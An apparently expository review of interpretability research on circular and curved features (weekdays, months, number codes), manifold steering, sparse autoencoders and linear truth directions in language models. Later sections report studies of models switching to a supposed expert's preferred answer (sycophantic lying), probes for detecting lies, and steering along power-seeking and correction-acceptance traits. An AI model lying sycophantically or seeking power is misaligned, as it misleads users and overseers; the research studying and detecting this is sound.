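Any two features can share a plane, so a two-dimensional picture doesn't prove that a model has a two-dimensional feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a definition that separates the cases. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if one can rotate and shift its coordinates, then split them into two parts, a and b, so that one of these conditions holds:

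- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a) × p(b). The latitude and longitude of places might be like this.
- The feature is a mixture of cases that never overlap, and b is zero in one of them. Breeds of dog might be like this, if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation satisfies either condition. A feature whose points are spread continuously around a circle is irreducible. The points obey x² + y² = 1, so x determines y up to its sign, and the coordinates remain dependent after any rotation. A straight line meets the circle at no more than two points, so no line contains more than a negligible share of the data.

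Seven separate points are a harder case, because a line through two of them contains two-sevenths of the data. Real activations rarely meet exact conditions, so Engels and colleagues used two scores instead. One measures how much information the first part gives about the second, using the rotation that minimizes this amount. The other is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line.

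### Finding the weekday circle

To find such features, Engels and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders or used existing ones for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They expected an autoencoder to cover a circle with many similar directions, so they grouped its directions by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the ones for days, months and twentieth-century years all formed circles, and they ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the combined scores. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral.

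To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B got 29 of 49 day questions and 143 of 144 month questions right, and Mistral got 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so having a circle isn't enough to do the arithmetic.

They then changed the day inside the two larger models, at the token that names it:

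1. Train a linear probe to turn the activation into a point on a circle, (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7), where k is the number of the day.
2. Replace that point with the one for a different day.
3. Set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts, which removes other traces of the original day.

In early layers, moving only the activation's position on the circle to a new day changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about that day. Engels and colleagues also tried points inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

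The plane of the circle therefore encodes the day of the week, and later layers can use that information. This counts against the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues still call the circle linear in a looser sense, because it lies in a plane that linear probes can find.

A linear probe can pick out a single day of the week. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, a probe that points at Monday gives Monday a score of 1, Sunday and Tuesday 0.62, and the other days less. A threshold of 0.8 then separates Monday from the rest perfectly, so perfect accuracy is not evidence that a feature has only one dimension.

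### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by rotating around the circle of months. Small transformers trained only on this kind of arithmetic do something similar to rotation.

Feucht and colleagues first used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines the month with the number to add. At the last token of the prompt, they could change either input with over 95% accuracy just before the feedforward part of layer 18. Just after it, accuracy for the month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the answer had appeared. The same happened at that layer for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Yet they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25. The circle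 was present at the word "August", the kind of position where Engels and colleagues had intervened.

Patching between tasks gave more direct evidence. When Feucht and colleagues copied the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February", and such patches worked about as often as the model normally got month questions right. When they copied from month questions into sums, the model gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting those where it answered 114 instead of 14, and never answered with a month.

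The patches also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. A calendar circle puts 9 and 21 at the same point, so it can't have carried this information. For some questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the patch revealed the correct sum, 30, so the model had added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

The neurons here support the same account, which matters because learned directions can mislead, as the copying network showed. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18's feedforward part, that write to the directions carrying the sum. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86%.

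These neurons use circles too, but the circles belong to the decimal system. For a sum n, they write values close to

(cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T), for T = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100

On the circle with T = 10, the numbers 14 and 24 share a point. With T = 100 they are 36 degrees apart, but 14 and 15 are only 3.6 degrees apart. The smaller periods help the model choose between nearby answers. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons for T = 2, which separate odd from even, probability moved to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

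Kantamneni and Tegmark described a similar code in 2025. The models they studied represented numbers as points on a helix, which combines circles like these with a direction along which the number increases.

Number circles are a better counterexample to the one-dimensional claim than the weekday circle, because the model seems to compute with them. One can always describe a circle as two one-dimensional features, its sine and its cosine, but neither alone identifies a position on the circle. The exception is the period T = 2, which needs only one direction. Feucht and colleagues could also use probes trained on ordinary sums to steer the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours, but only when they made the features ten times their normal strength. They studied one model, so others may add months differently.

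### A ring or seven spokes

Even at the word "Monday", the ring may not be continuous, although an earlier result suggested that the space between two days might represent the time of day. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday.

In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) averaged a model's activations for each day of the week, working mainly with Llama-3.1-8B. They drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages and moved activations along it in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output changed little near each day's average and quickly between them.

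They also measured the model's sensitivity at each point, using the overall size of the Jacobian from layer 2 to layer 28. Earlier work suggests that small changes have less effect where a model's activations normally lie. Sensitivity dipped at seven points, one at each day, and these dips extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel.

If the positions between days on the ring mean something, some text should produce activations there. Gupta and colleagues first tried clock times, in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." The time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as the times did.

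Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Steering by the same amount along a time-of-day direction outside the weekday plane changed it by one to two hours. So the model does represent the time of day, but almost entirely outside that plane.

When a sentence was uncertain between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", most activations still stayed near one of the two days' spokes instead of filling the gap between them. They moved inwards as the odds evened out, and at even odds they were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain.

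In ordinary web text, most of the scatter among activations for the same day came from shifts shared by all seven days, although the wide scatter had made this text seem more promising at first. Gupta and colleagues found these shifts by keeping the preceding words and swapping in the other six days. Subtracting the shared shifts reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius and left seven clusters.

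The staircase is the least certain part of this evidence. Some of the staircase comes from the scores of the weekday names, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably mark normal activations. Weekdays also have only seven separate values, so a continuous property such as colour might behave differently.

If Gupta and colleagues are right, the weekday circle is barely a problem for the one-dimensional version of the hypothesis. Each spoke is a direction, and the distance along it is a strength. Because the seven spokes are never active together, they meet the second of Engels and colleagues' conditions, so the feature is, strictly speaking, reducible. The angles between the directions are still unusual. Neighbouring days in the plane have a cosine similarity of about 0.6, whereas directions in the usual picture of superposition are nearly perpendicular.

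### Why months and days form circles

The circle of months could come from the text that models learn from. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* traces it to how often two months appear together in that text, which depends mostly on the time between them. January, for example, appears with February about as often as June does with July.

Let M be the part of the co-occurrence table described earlier that covers the months. If the entry for months j and k depends only on the interval, it is C(j − k), where C is the same in both directions and repeats every 12 months. Now multiply the table by a wave that completes one cycle a year:

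Σₖ C(j − k) cos(2πk/12) = λ cos(2πj/12), where λ = Σₘ C(m) cos(2πm/12)

The sine terms cancel because C is symmetric, so M changes only the wave's size. The wave is therefore an eigenvector of M, with eigenvalue λ. The matching sine wave is another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue.

Word-vector methods store the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. When co-occurrence falls smoothly with the interval between months, these are the slowest waves. Apart from a constant that all the months share, the main coordinates of month j are therefore proportional to (cos 2πj/12, sin 2πj/12), so the months lie on a circle. Faster waves add smaller ripples. Historical years don't wrap around, so the same theory predicts an open curve for them.

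The proofs cover simple word vectors, but the predicted shapes also matched those in language models. The months still formed a circle in word vectors built from Wikipedia after the researchers removed every co-occurrence between two months. Words such as "ski" and "beach" are associated with particular seasons, and their co-occurrences with the months were enough to recover the months' order.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) attribute the circle to compression. They turned Wikipedia passages into lists of 10,000 yes-or-no entries, one for each common word, and trained a small network to rebuild each list from far fewer numbers. Each month was a separate one-dimensional feature by design, yet the months' directions formed a circle.

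Prieto and colleagues show that overlap between directions, which the standard account of superposition treats as noise, helps when features occur together. If "December" is present, its overlap with "Christmas" raises the network's estimate that "Christmas" is present too, as it often is. In a smaller experiment, they gave networks 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle. Networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Those with six to ten arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and those with 12 gave each feature its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

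Both explanations start from words that occur together, but they disagree about whether the circle depends on having few dimensions. Word vectors have to reproduce the table of co-occurrences, so they form a circle even with as many dimensions as words. Prieto and colleagues' network has to rebuild the words themselves, and it can do this without the circle once it has enough dimensions. A language model does neither task exactly. If month circles disappeared in larger models with more dimensions, that would support the compression explanation.

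A third possibility is that a network builds a shape because a calculation requires it. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to judge the relative positions of pairs of US cities, using data in which no two cities were correlated, and it learned a map. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the directions representing the cities' coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those directions.

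They call a feature like this value-coding because the network stores a quantity. They call a feature like "the word December is present" presence-coding. These studies suggest that Llama's month circle is an arrangement of presence-coding features inherited from text, while its number circles store values that the model uses in calculations. None of these studies tested both kinds in the same language model, so this is an inference.

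### Steering along a curve

Whatever its origin, the circle causes trouble for anyone who steers in a straight line. Put the seven days on a circle of radius 1 and move from Monday to Thursday. The angle between them is 3 × 360°/7, or about 154.3 degrees. The midpoint of the straight path is therefore

cos(154.3° / 2) ≈ 0.22

from the centre, where the position carries little information about the day. Tuesday or Wednesday is the nearest day for only 29% of the straight path, compared with two-thirds of the path around the circle.

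In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared moving Llama 3.1 8B's activations along a manifold with moving them along a straight line. A manifold here is a curve or surface in activation space that contains the values of one concept, such as the days of the week. They fitted a manifold through the average activations for each answer at layer 28, then replaced the model's activations with points along it. The model's answer moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes had more total probability than any single day.

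To measure how unnatural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues compared the output probabilities p at each step with the closest point q on a curve fitted to the model's normal outputs, using

d(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

This measure is zero when p and q are identical. Its sum along the route was 0.34 for the weekday curve and 0.93 for the straight line. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the straight line did 2.8 times worse on average. A reverse search, which optimised activations to produce natural outputs, also gave paths that bent towards the fitted curve.

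Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that steering depends on finding the right geometry rather than the right direction. Gupta and colleagues object to part of the evidence. Layer 28 is close to the output, where small movements change word scores almost directly, so smooth changes are unsurprising. On the same prompts, steering at layer 2 produced abrupt steps. The straight path leaves the region of normal activations, but a smooth response along the curve doesn't prove that the points between two days mean anything.

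For behaviors such as power-seeking, nobody knows the curve in advance. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) look for one by computing polynomial combinations of an activation's entries, such as x², xy and y². In these coordinates, the circle x² + y² = 1 lies in a plane. They steer in a straight line there and convert the result back into an ordinary activation, which produces a curved path.

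| Trait | Phi-3.5-mini, line | Phi-3.5-mini, curve | Llama-3.2-1B, line | Llama-3.2-1B, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humor | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
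| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

The first four rows give the increase, in percentage points, in the probability of the answer that shows the behavior. The other four give the increase in the score, out of 100, that another language model assigned to the replies.

The results in the table are mixed, although Raval and colleagues describe their method as consistently better. In Llama, the straight-line method did better on accepting correction and on three of the four tones. In Phi, it barely affected the multiple-choice answers, though it changed the tone of replies by 61 points or more. Poor tuning of the straight-line method for those questions could explain some of the gap.

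Results like these are mainly evidence against the intervention notion of linearity, in which adding one vector changes a concept and nothing else. A linear probe can still read the concept, as the weekday probe above does perfectly on a circle.

### How sparse autoencoders divide a curve

Sparse autoencoders rebuild activations from straight directions, which makes curves awkward to represent. Ideally, an autoencoder would use the same few directions for every point on a curve, and those directions would span the plane or space that contains it. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and found that none did this.

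The autoencoders spread each curve over many heavily overlapping features, each covering part of it. On the curve for calendar years, some features responded to the last digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, while others responded to the decade. Rebuilding a curve took many more features than the curve had dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution. It may explain why steering with a single feature often works badly, since the feature describes only a small stretch of the curve and a large push in its direction moves the activation off the curve.

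Dilution also makes curves hard to find. Bhalla and colleagues failed to regroup the pieces for colours, days and temperatures by the similarity of their directions, the method Engels and colleagues had used. Grouping the pieces by which ones tend to be active together worked better. Engels and colleagues were unsure why they had found so few interpretable features with several dimensions, and a weak grouping method is one possible reason.

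Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026) defend the view that each feature is a single direction. They assume that every representation is a sum of a few features from one large dictionary, and that every combination of features up to some size occurs. They then prove that this dictionary is essentially unique, and call its features atomic. To describe the same representations exactly, a smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many features for some inputs.

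The theory predicts that a small autoencoder will find the commonest atomic features, and that larger ones will keep these and add rarer ones. Earlier studies had reported that features split or change as autoencoders grow. Peng and colleagues tested the prediction on two text-embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors:

- About 70% of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger one, up to 131,072 features.
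- Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across autoencoders trained on different texts. For principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, the figure was never above 15%.
- Some broad features disappeared in medium-sized autoencoders and came back in larger ones. One example was a feature for words that begin with "a".

So many directions recur across autoencoders that they are unlikely to be accidents of training, which is good evidence for more than the weak version of the hypothesis. It doesn't establish the strong version, because a stable direction can still be one piece of a curve. A feature for Monday could recur in every autoencoder whether the days form a ring or lie along seven separate directions. The uniqueness proof also requires features to occur in every combination, and days of the week don't, since a single word can't name both Monday and Thursday.

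### Onion codes

All the shapes so far lie in spaces that linear methods can find. The clearest counterexample to the strong version of the hypothesis is a code whose features have no separate directions. Csordás and others found such a code in 2024 in recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a single running activation. They trained the networks to repeat a sequence of tokens, and the smallest networks stored the tokens at different magnitudes instead of in different directions, in layers like those of an onion.

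A simple invented version has two tokens, A = 1 and B = −1, and one number for memory:

h = first token + ½ × second token

| Sequence | h |
|---|---|
| A, A | 1.5 |
| A, B | 0.5 |
| B, A | −0.5 |
| B, B | −1.5 |

The sign of h gives the first token. The second token alternates between A and B down the table, so no single threshold can separate the two. A linear probe therefore gets the second token right for at most three of the four sequences, even though h determines it exactly. To read the second token, one has to identify the first, subtract its contribution from h, and check the sign of what is left. Adding a fixed vector wouldn't reliably change the second token either.

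Larger networks in the same study gave the tokens separate directions. The smaller networks' result refutes the claim that neural networks store every feature linearly, but it doesn't contradict the weak version of the hypothesis. It comes from small networks on an artificial task, so it doesn't show that language models store facts this way.

A true-or-false label doesn't need a circle, because it has only two values and two points always lie on a line. Degrees of confidence might need more than one direction, since some studies report curved encodings of probability distributions. A linear probe can still miss a feature with only two values, as it does with the second token in the onion code.

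## Directions that separate true statements from false ones

Language models seem to have a truth direction for simple factual statements. Marks and Tegmark made the best-known case for it in 2023, using three LLaMA-2 models. To find out whether a model represents truth the same way across subjects and sentence structures, they chose statements simple enough that the models had very probably learned which were true.

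### Cities, Spanish words and numbers

Most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets follow templates. One contains statements about which country a city is in, one contains translations of Spanish words, and two compare numbers, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Others negate the statements about cities and Spanish words, or join two city statements with "and" or "or". For the false city statements, they drew wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones. Otherwise "China", which has many large cities, might have appeared mostly in true statements, and a probe could have learned to detect the word instead of truth.

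A probe might also detect how probable a text is, since true statements tend to be more probable. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B gave it was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for statements about Spanish words. For negated statements, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89, because the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on 10,000 texts that end in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes separated true statements from false ones well for Spanish words, but did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability conflict.

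Probes trained to tell true statements from false ones did much better. In the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on number comparisons were over 95% accurate on Spanish translations, though the two subjects have little in common except that some of the statements in each are true.

Probes generally transferred better when their training data included statements and their opposites. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model may also represent how closely two things are associated. Beijing and China are closely associated in both the true statement "Beijing is in China" and the false statement "Beijing is not in China", so a probe trained on both kinds of sentence can't rely on association to tell true from false.

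### More general directions in stronger models

How far a truth direction generalises depends on the model and the layer. In LLaMA-2-13B, the same line separated true from false for both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, but the true statements of each kind were at opposite ends. In the 70B model, they were at the same end. In early layers of the 13B model, true and false were also reversed between statements about cities and their negations. The two sets then separated along perpendicular directions, and finally lined up in later layers.

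In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics in eight Llama models and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as a success, so the trend across models is better evidence than the success on all six topics.

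Probes trained on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for probes on the trained model. The probes on the trained model were therefore detecting something produced by training.

Probes can still fail on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues found that transfer could fall to chance when judging a statement required counting through a list of more than two items, even on a familiar subject. The truth of arithmetic statements also continued to emerge through the late layers, whereas factual truth appeared early and became separate from polarity in the middle layers. A probe at one layer may therefore work better for facts the model recalls than for answers it has to work out.

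### Turning false statements into true ones

To test whether the models use these directions, Marks and Tegmark gave them Spanish translations and had them complete the verdict with "TRUE" or "FALSE". They added each probe's direction to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one. With D for the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the effect on false statements was

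(D after steering − D before) / (D for true statements − D before)

An effect of 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did genuine ones.

| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
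| Larger and smaller numbers | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Larger and smaller numbers | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

A direction learned from statements about cities could almost completely reverse a model's true-or-false labels for statements about Spanish words. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the direction both transferred to a new subject and changed the output as a truth direction should.

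Some of the advantage of the difference of means may come from the length of the vectors. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement's representation would give the same probe output as the average true statement. The difference-of-means vector δ already has the right length, while a logistic regression vector at an angle φ to δ has a length of only |δ| cos φ, so it gets shorter as the angle grows.

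The direction found by contrasting likely and unlikely text is a bigger problem. Intervening along it also had a large effect, although probes trained on that text were poor at detecting truth. The interventions used only Spanish translations, where truth and probability almost coincide, so they can't show which of the two the models were responding to. The transfer to negated statements is better evidence that the truth directions don't just track probability. Neither test separates truth from what people commonly believe, because the statements are uncontroversial, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge.

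A few months earlier, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, had used similar directions to make a model's own answers more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In LLaMA-7B, they steered the 48 attention heads with the most accurate probes, the best of which reached 83%. As the model wrote each token of its answer, they added ασv to each chosen head's output, where v is the head's truth direction, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along v, and α sets the strength of the steering.

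Because "I have no comment" counts as truthful, the score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. With directions taken from 5% of the questions, the intervention raised this score from 30.5% to 43.5%. Putting solved examples in the prompt instead raised it to 49.5%, and doing both raised it to 51.4%. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the intervention doubled the score from 32.5% to 65.1%, with directions taken from half the questions.

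In the 5% test, LLaMA's accuracy at ranking a truthful answer above false ones rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%. The intervention changed what the model wrote more than how it ranked the given answers. But it improved multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, from 35.7% to 40.2%, so the effect wasn't limited to TruthfulQA.

### How a truth direction could form

A model trained to predict text isn't rewarded for being right about the world, so it isn't obvious why it would represent truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that keeping track of truth helps the model predict the next word, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. For example, after a text calls the moon landing a hoax, "flat" becomes a more likely way to finish "and the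 Earth is".

The evidence from real text that false statements tend to occur together is thin. In a collection of news articles with labelled events, about 2.1% of the events were labelled certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance predicts. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, not whether its statements are true. For example, "Nobody resigned" contains a false event under this labelling, even though the sentence may be true.

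The toy model makes a better case. Each training text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Suppose there are A possible attributes, where A is large, and the model has memorised the correct ones. If it ignores the first pair when predicting the last token, its average loss is about

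−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log[(1 − ρ)/A]

If it works out from the first pair whether the text is true, it loses nothing on true texts and log A on false ones, or (1 − ρ) log A on average. The saving is therefore

−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This is one bit when half the texts are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

A single attention layer can distinguish true texts from false ones by comparing the attribute it has memorised with the one in the text. Ravfogel and colleagues found that the layer adds the vector for the expected attribute and subtracts the vector for the actual one, and does much the same for the subject. These terms cancel in a true text. Suppose that all the vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and that the layer halves these terms because it averages over two tokens. Suppose also that the rest of the activation is the sum of a token vector and a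 position vector. The activation for a true text then has length √2. In a false text, the four leftover terms add 4 × ¼ = 1 to the squared length, so the length is √3.

This difference in length becomes a difference along a direction when the network divides each activation by its length. The activation's component along the position vector is then 1/√2 = 0.71 for true texts and 1/√3 = 0.58 for false ones, so a linear probe can now separate them.

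When ρ was 0.99, the model memorised the attributes within about 1,000 training batches. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, at about the time the model began to give the memorised answer a lower probability in false texts. Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences showed the same two phases.

The match with large models is only partial. In Llama-3-8B, putting two false sentences before a factual one made the right answer about 4.5 times less likely than putting true sentences there did. Steering towards truth made the right answer more likely again. In Pythia-6.9B, however, memorisation and the truth signal grew together for much of training. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no sign that dividing by length created the signal in that model.

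Even if this account is right, it leaves open what the direction represents. The model might track whether a statement matches the facts it has memorised, or whether the statement usually appears alongside true ones. The toy data can't distinguish these, because the correct attribute is by definition the usual one and true statements are always paired with each other. Real text can distinguish them, because a popular myth often appears in otherwise reliable writing and a surprising truth may appear mostly in unreliable writing. A direction based on the surrounding text would classify the myth as true and the surprising truth as false.

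*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests a related distinction, between what is true and what sounds true. Its prompts contain examples that are obviously true or false, followed by test claims that are either surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, or common misconceptions. During training, models switched back and forth between following what was true and following what sounded true, with no steady shift towards truth.

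### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer well beyond simple facts. They trained probes on five kinds of truth, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B:

- Definitional: a triangle has three sides.
- Empirical: water boils at 100°C at sea level.
- Logical: if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
- Fictional: Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.
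- Ethical: judgements of whether an action is wrong.

Ying and colleagues also built two datasets of lies. For the dataset of sycophantic lies, they asked the model science questions, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. The model switched to the expert's answer 8.5% of the time. They paired these cases with ones in which the same expert preferred the model's original answer and the model kept it.

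The other dataset begins with the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user now expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues count the true ones as lies. They call this expectation-inverted lying.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data, and the probes for the five kinds of truth also worked well on each other's data. The probe trained on definitional truth, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth, but only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying.

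The probe's score of 0.55 on sycophantic lying means that it barely distinguished lies from honest answers. On expectation-inverted lying, the labels are reversed, so a probe that detected only literal truth would score close to 0, and one that detected only whether the model did as the user expected would score close to 1. A score near the middle suggests that the probe detected a mixture of the two, or neither.

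When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains, it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. They conclude that a domain-general truth direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. But this direction can't represent literal truth, because the training data labeled true statements as lies in one domain.

A probe trained jointly on two domains can also succeed when the model has no feature common to both. Suppose truth about facts lies along a direction a, honesty towards experts lies along a perpendicular direction b, and the activations in each domain don't vary along the other's direction. A probe along a + b will then work perfectly in both domains.

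Post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into a chat assistant, seems to weaken the connection further. Probes trained on truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the 8 and 70 billion parameter Llama models before post-training, and 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the change in geometry could accompany sycophancy without causing it. In the Qwen models, the change appeared only with stronger regularisation of the probes.

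*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) attributes the apparent separation between lying and sycophancy to differences in prompt format. When both tasks used identical templates, their most important attention heads overlapped by 40% to 87% across twelve models. Both findings could be right, because one head can write along different directions for different tasks.

### Comparing probes by angle

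Earlier papers reached different conclusions about whether truth has a general direction. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports that probes trained on more varied data, drawn from over 40 datasets, transferred better, and that the number of examples mattered less. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. Probes for different tasks pointed in nearly perpendicular directions and failed to transfer, and combining several probes didn't fix this.

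Ying and colleagues argue that the ordinary angle between probes is misleading. Their activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary appreciably along fewer than 100. Two probes can differ greatly in the other dimensions without classifying anything differently. They therefore weight the cosine by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

For example, the probes a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8. If activations have a variance of 100 in the first entry and 1 in the second, and the two entries are uncorrelated, the weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83.

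Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine between two probes predicted one probe's AUROC on the other's dataset with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is less surprising because the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect there, another probe with closely matching scores will also do well. Researchers need labels from the new domain to train that first probe, so they can't use the measure to find out in advance that a probe will miss an unfamiliar kind of lie.

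Nearly perpendicular probes may still measure almost the same thing, which weakens one argument against a general truth direction. This possibility does not affect the failures of transfer that Azizian and colleagues found.

### How many directions truth has

Li and colleagues found that a second probe, forced to be perpendicular to the first, still detected truthful answers better than chance. Ying and colleagues later applied INLP, which removes one probe direction after another, to all domains together. The first direction alone was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain, and several later directions also worked across domains.

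After removing the shared directions, Ying and colleagues could still find directions that worked in one domain but were close to chance in the others. When they instead erased everything linearly predictive of one kind of truth, probes for the other kinds still worked on their own data but transferred less well. They infer a spectrum in which some directions work in every domain, some in a few and some in only one. The narrowest directions could be quirks of the data, because a language model wrote most of the statements.

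*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) measures how much of the difference between true and false statements lies along one axis. Vicidomini took pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", subtracted their activations, and found the axis along which the differences were largest. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this axis had an AUROC of 0.94 on 45 pairs of common facts, compared with 0.99 for a trained linear probe. On a mixture of two broader datasets, the axis had 0.64 and the probe 0.84. Vicidomini concludes that truth takes up more dimensions when facts are unfamiliar or varied.

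But a linear probe also reads only one direction, so the gap shows that the axis of largest difference isn't the best one for classifying. Marks and Tegmark's account of tilted probes would predict this even if truth had a single direction. The drop on mixed data fits the view that truth directions vary with subject matter. The evidence that familiarity matters is weaker, since the gap grew only from 0.05 on common facts to 0.06 on a dataset where the model could complete about a third of the items.

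Finding several truth directions doesn't necessarily mean that truth has several dimensions. A model could copy one true-or-false value into five perpendicular directions, and a probe could read that value from any of them. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) distinguishes the number of dimensions that activations occupy from the number that help to classify them, but neither number measures how many the model uses.

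### A general direction the model may not use

Ying and colleagues tested use by steering Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they paired the correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

log P(correct) − log P(wrong)

Steering along domain-specific directions raised the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by about 5% on average, and steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. The effects were largest when the model already gave the correct answer a much higher probability, and close to zero when it gave the wrong answer a higher one, so steering rarely corrected mistakes.

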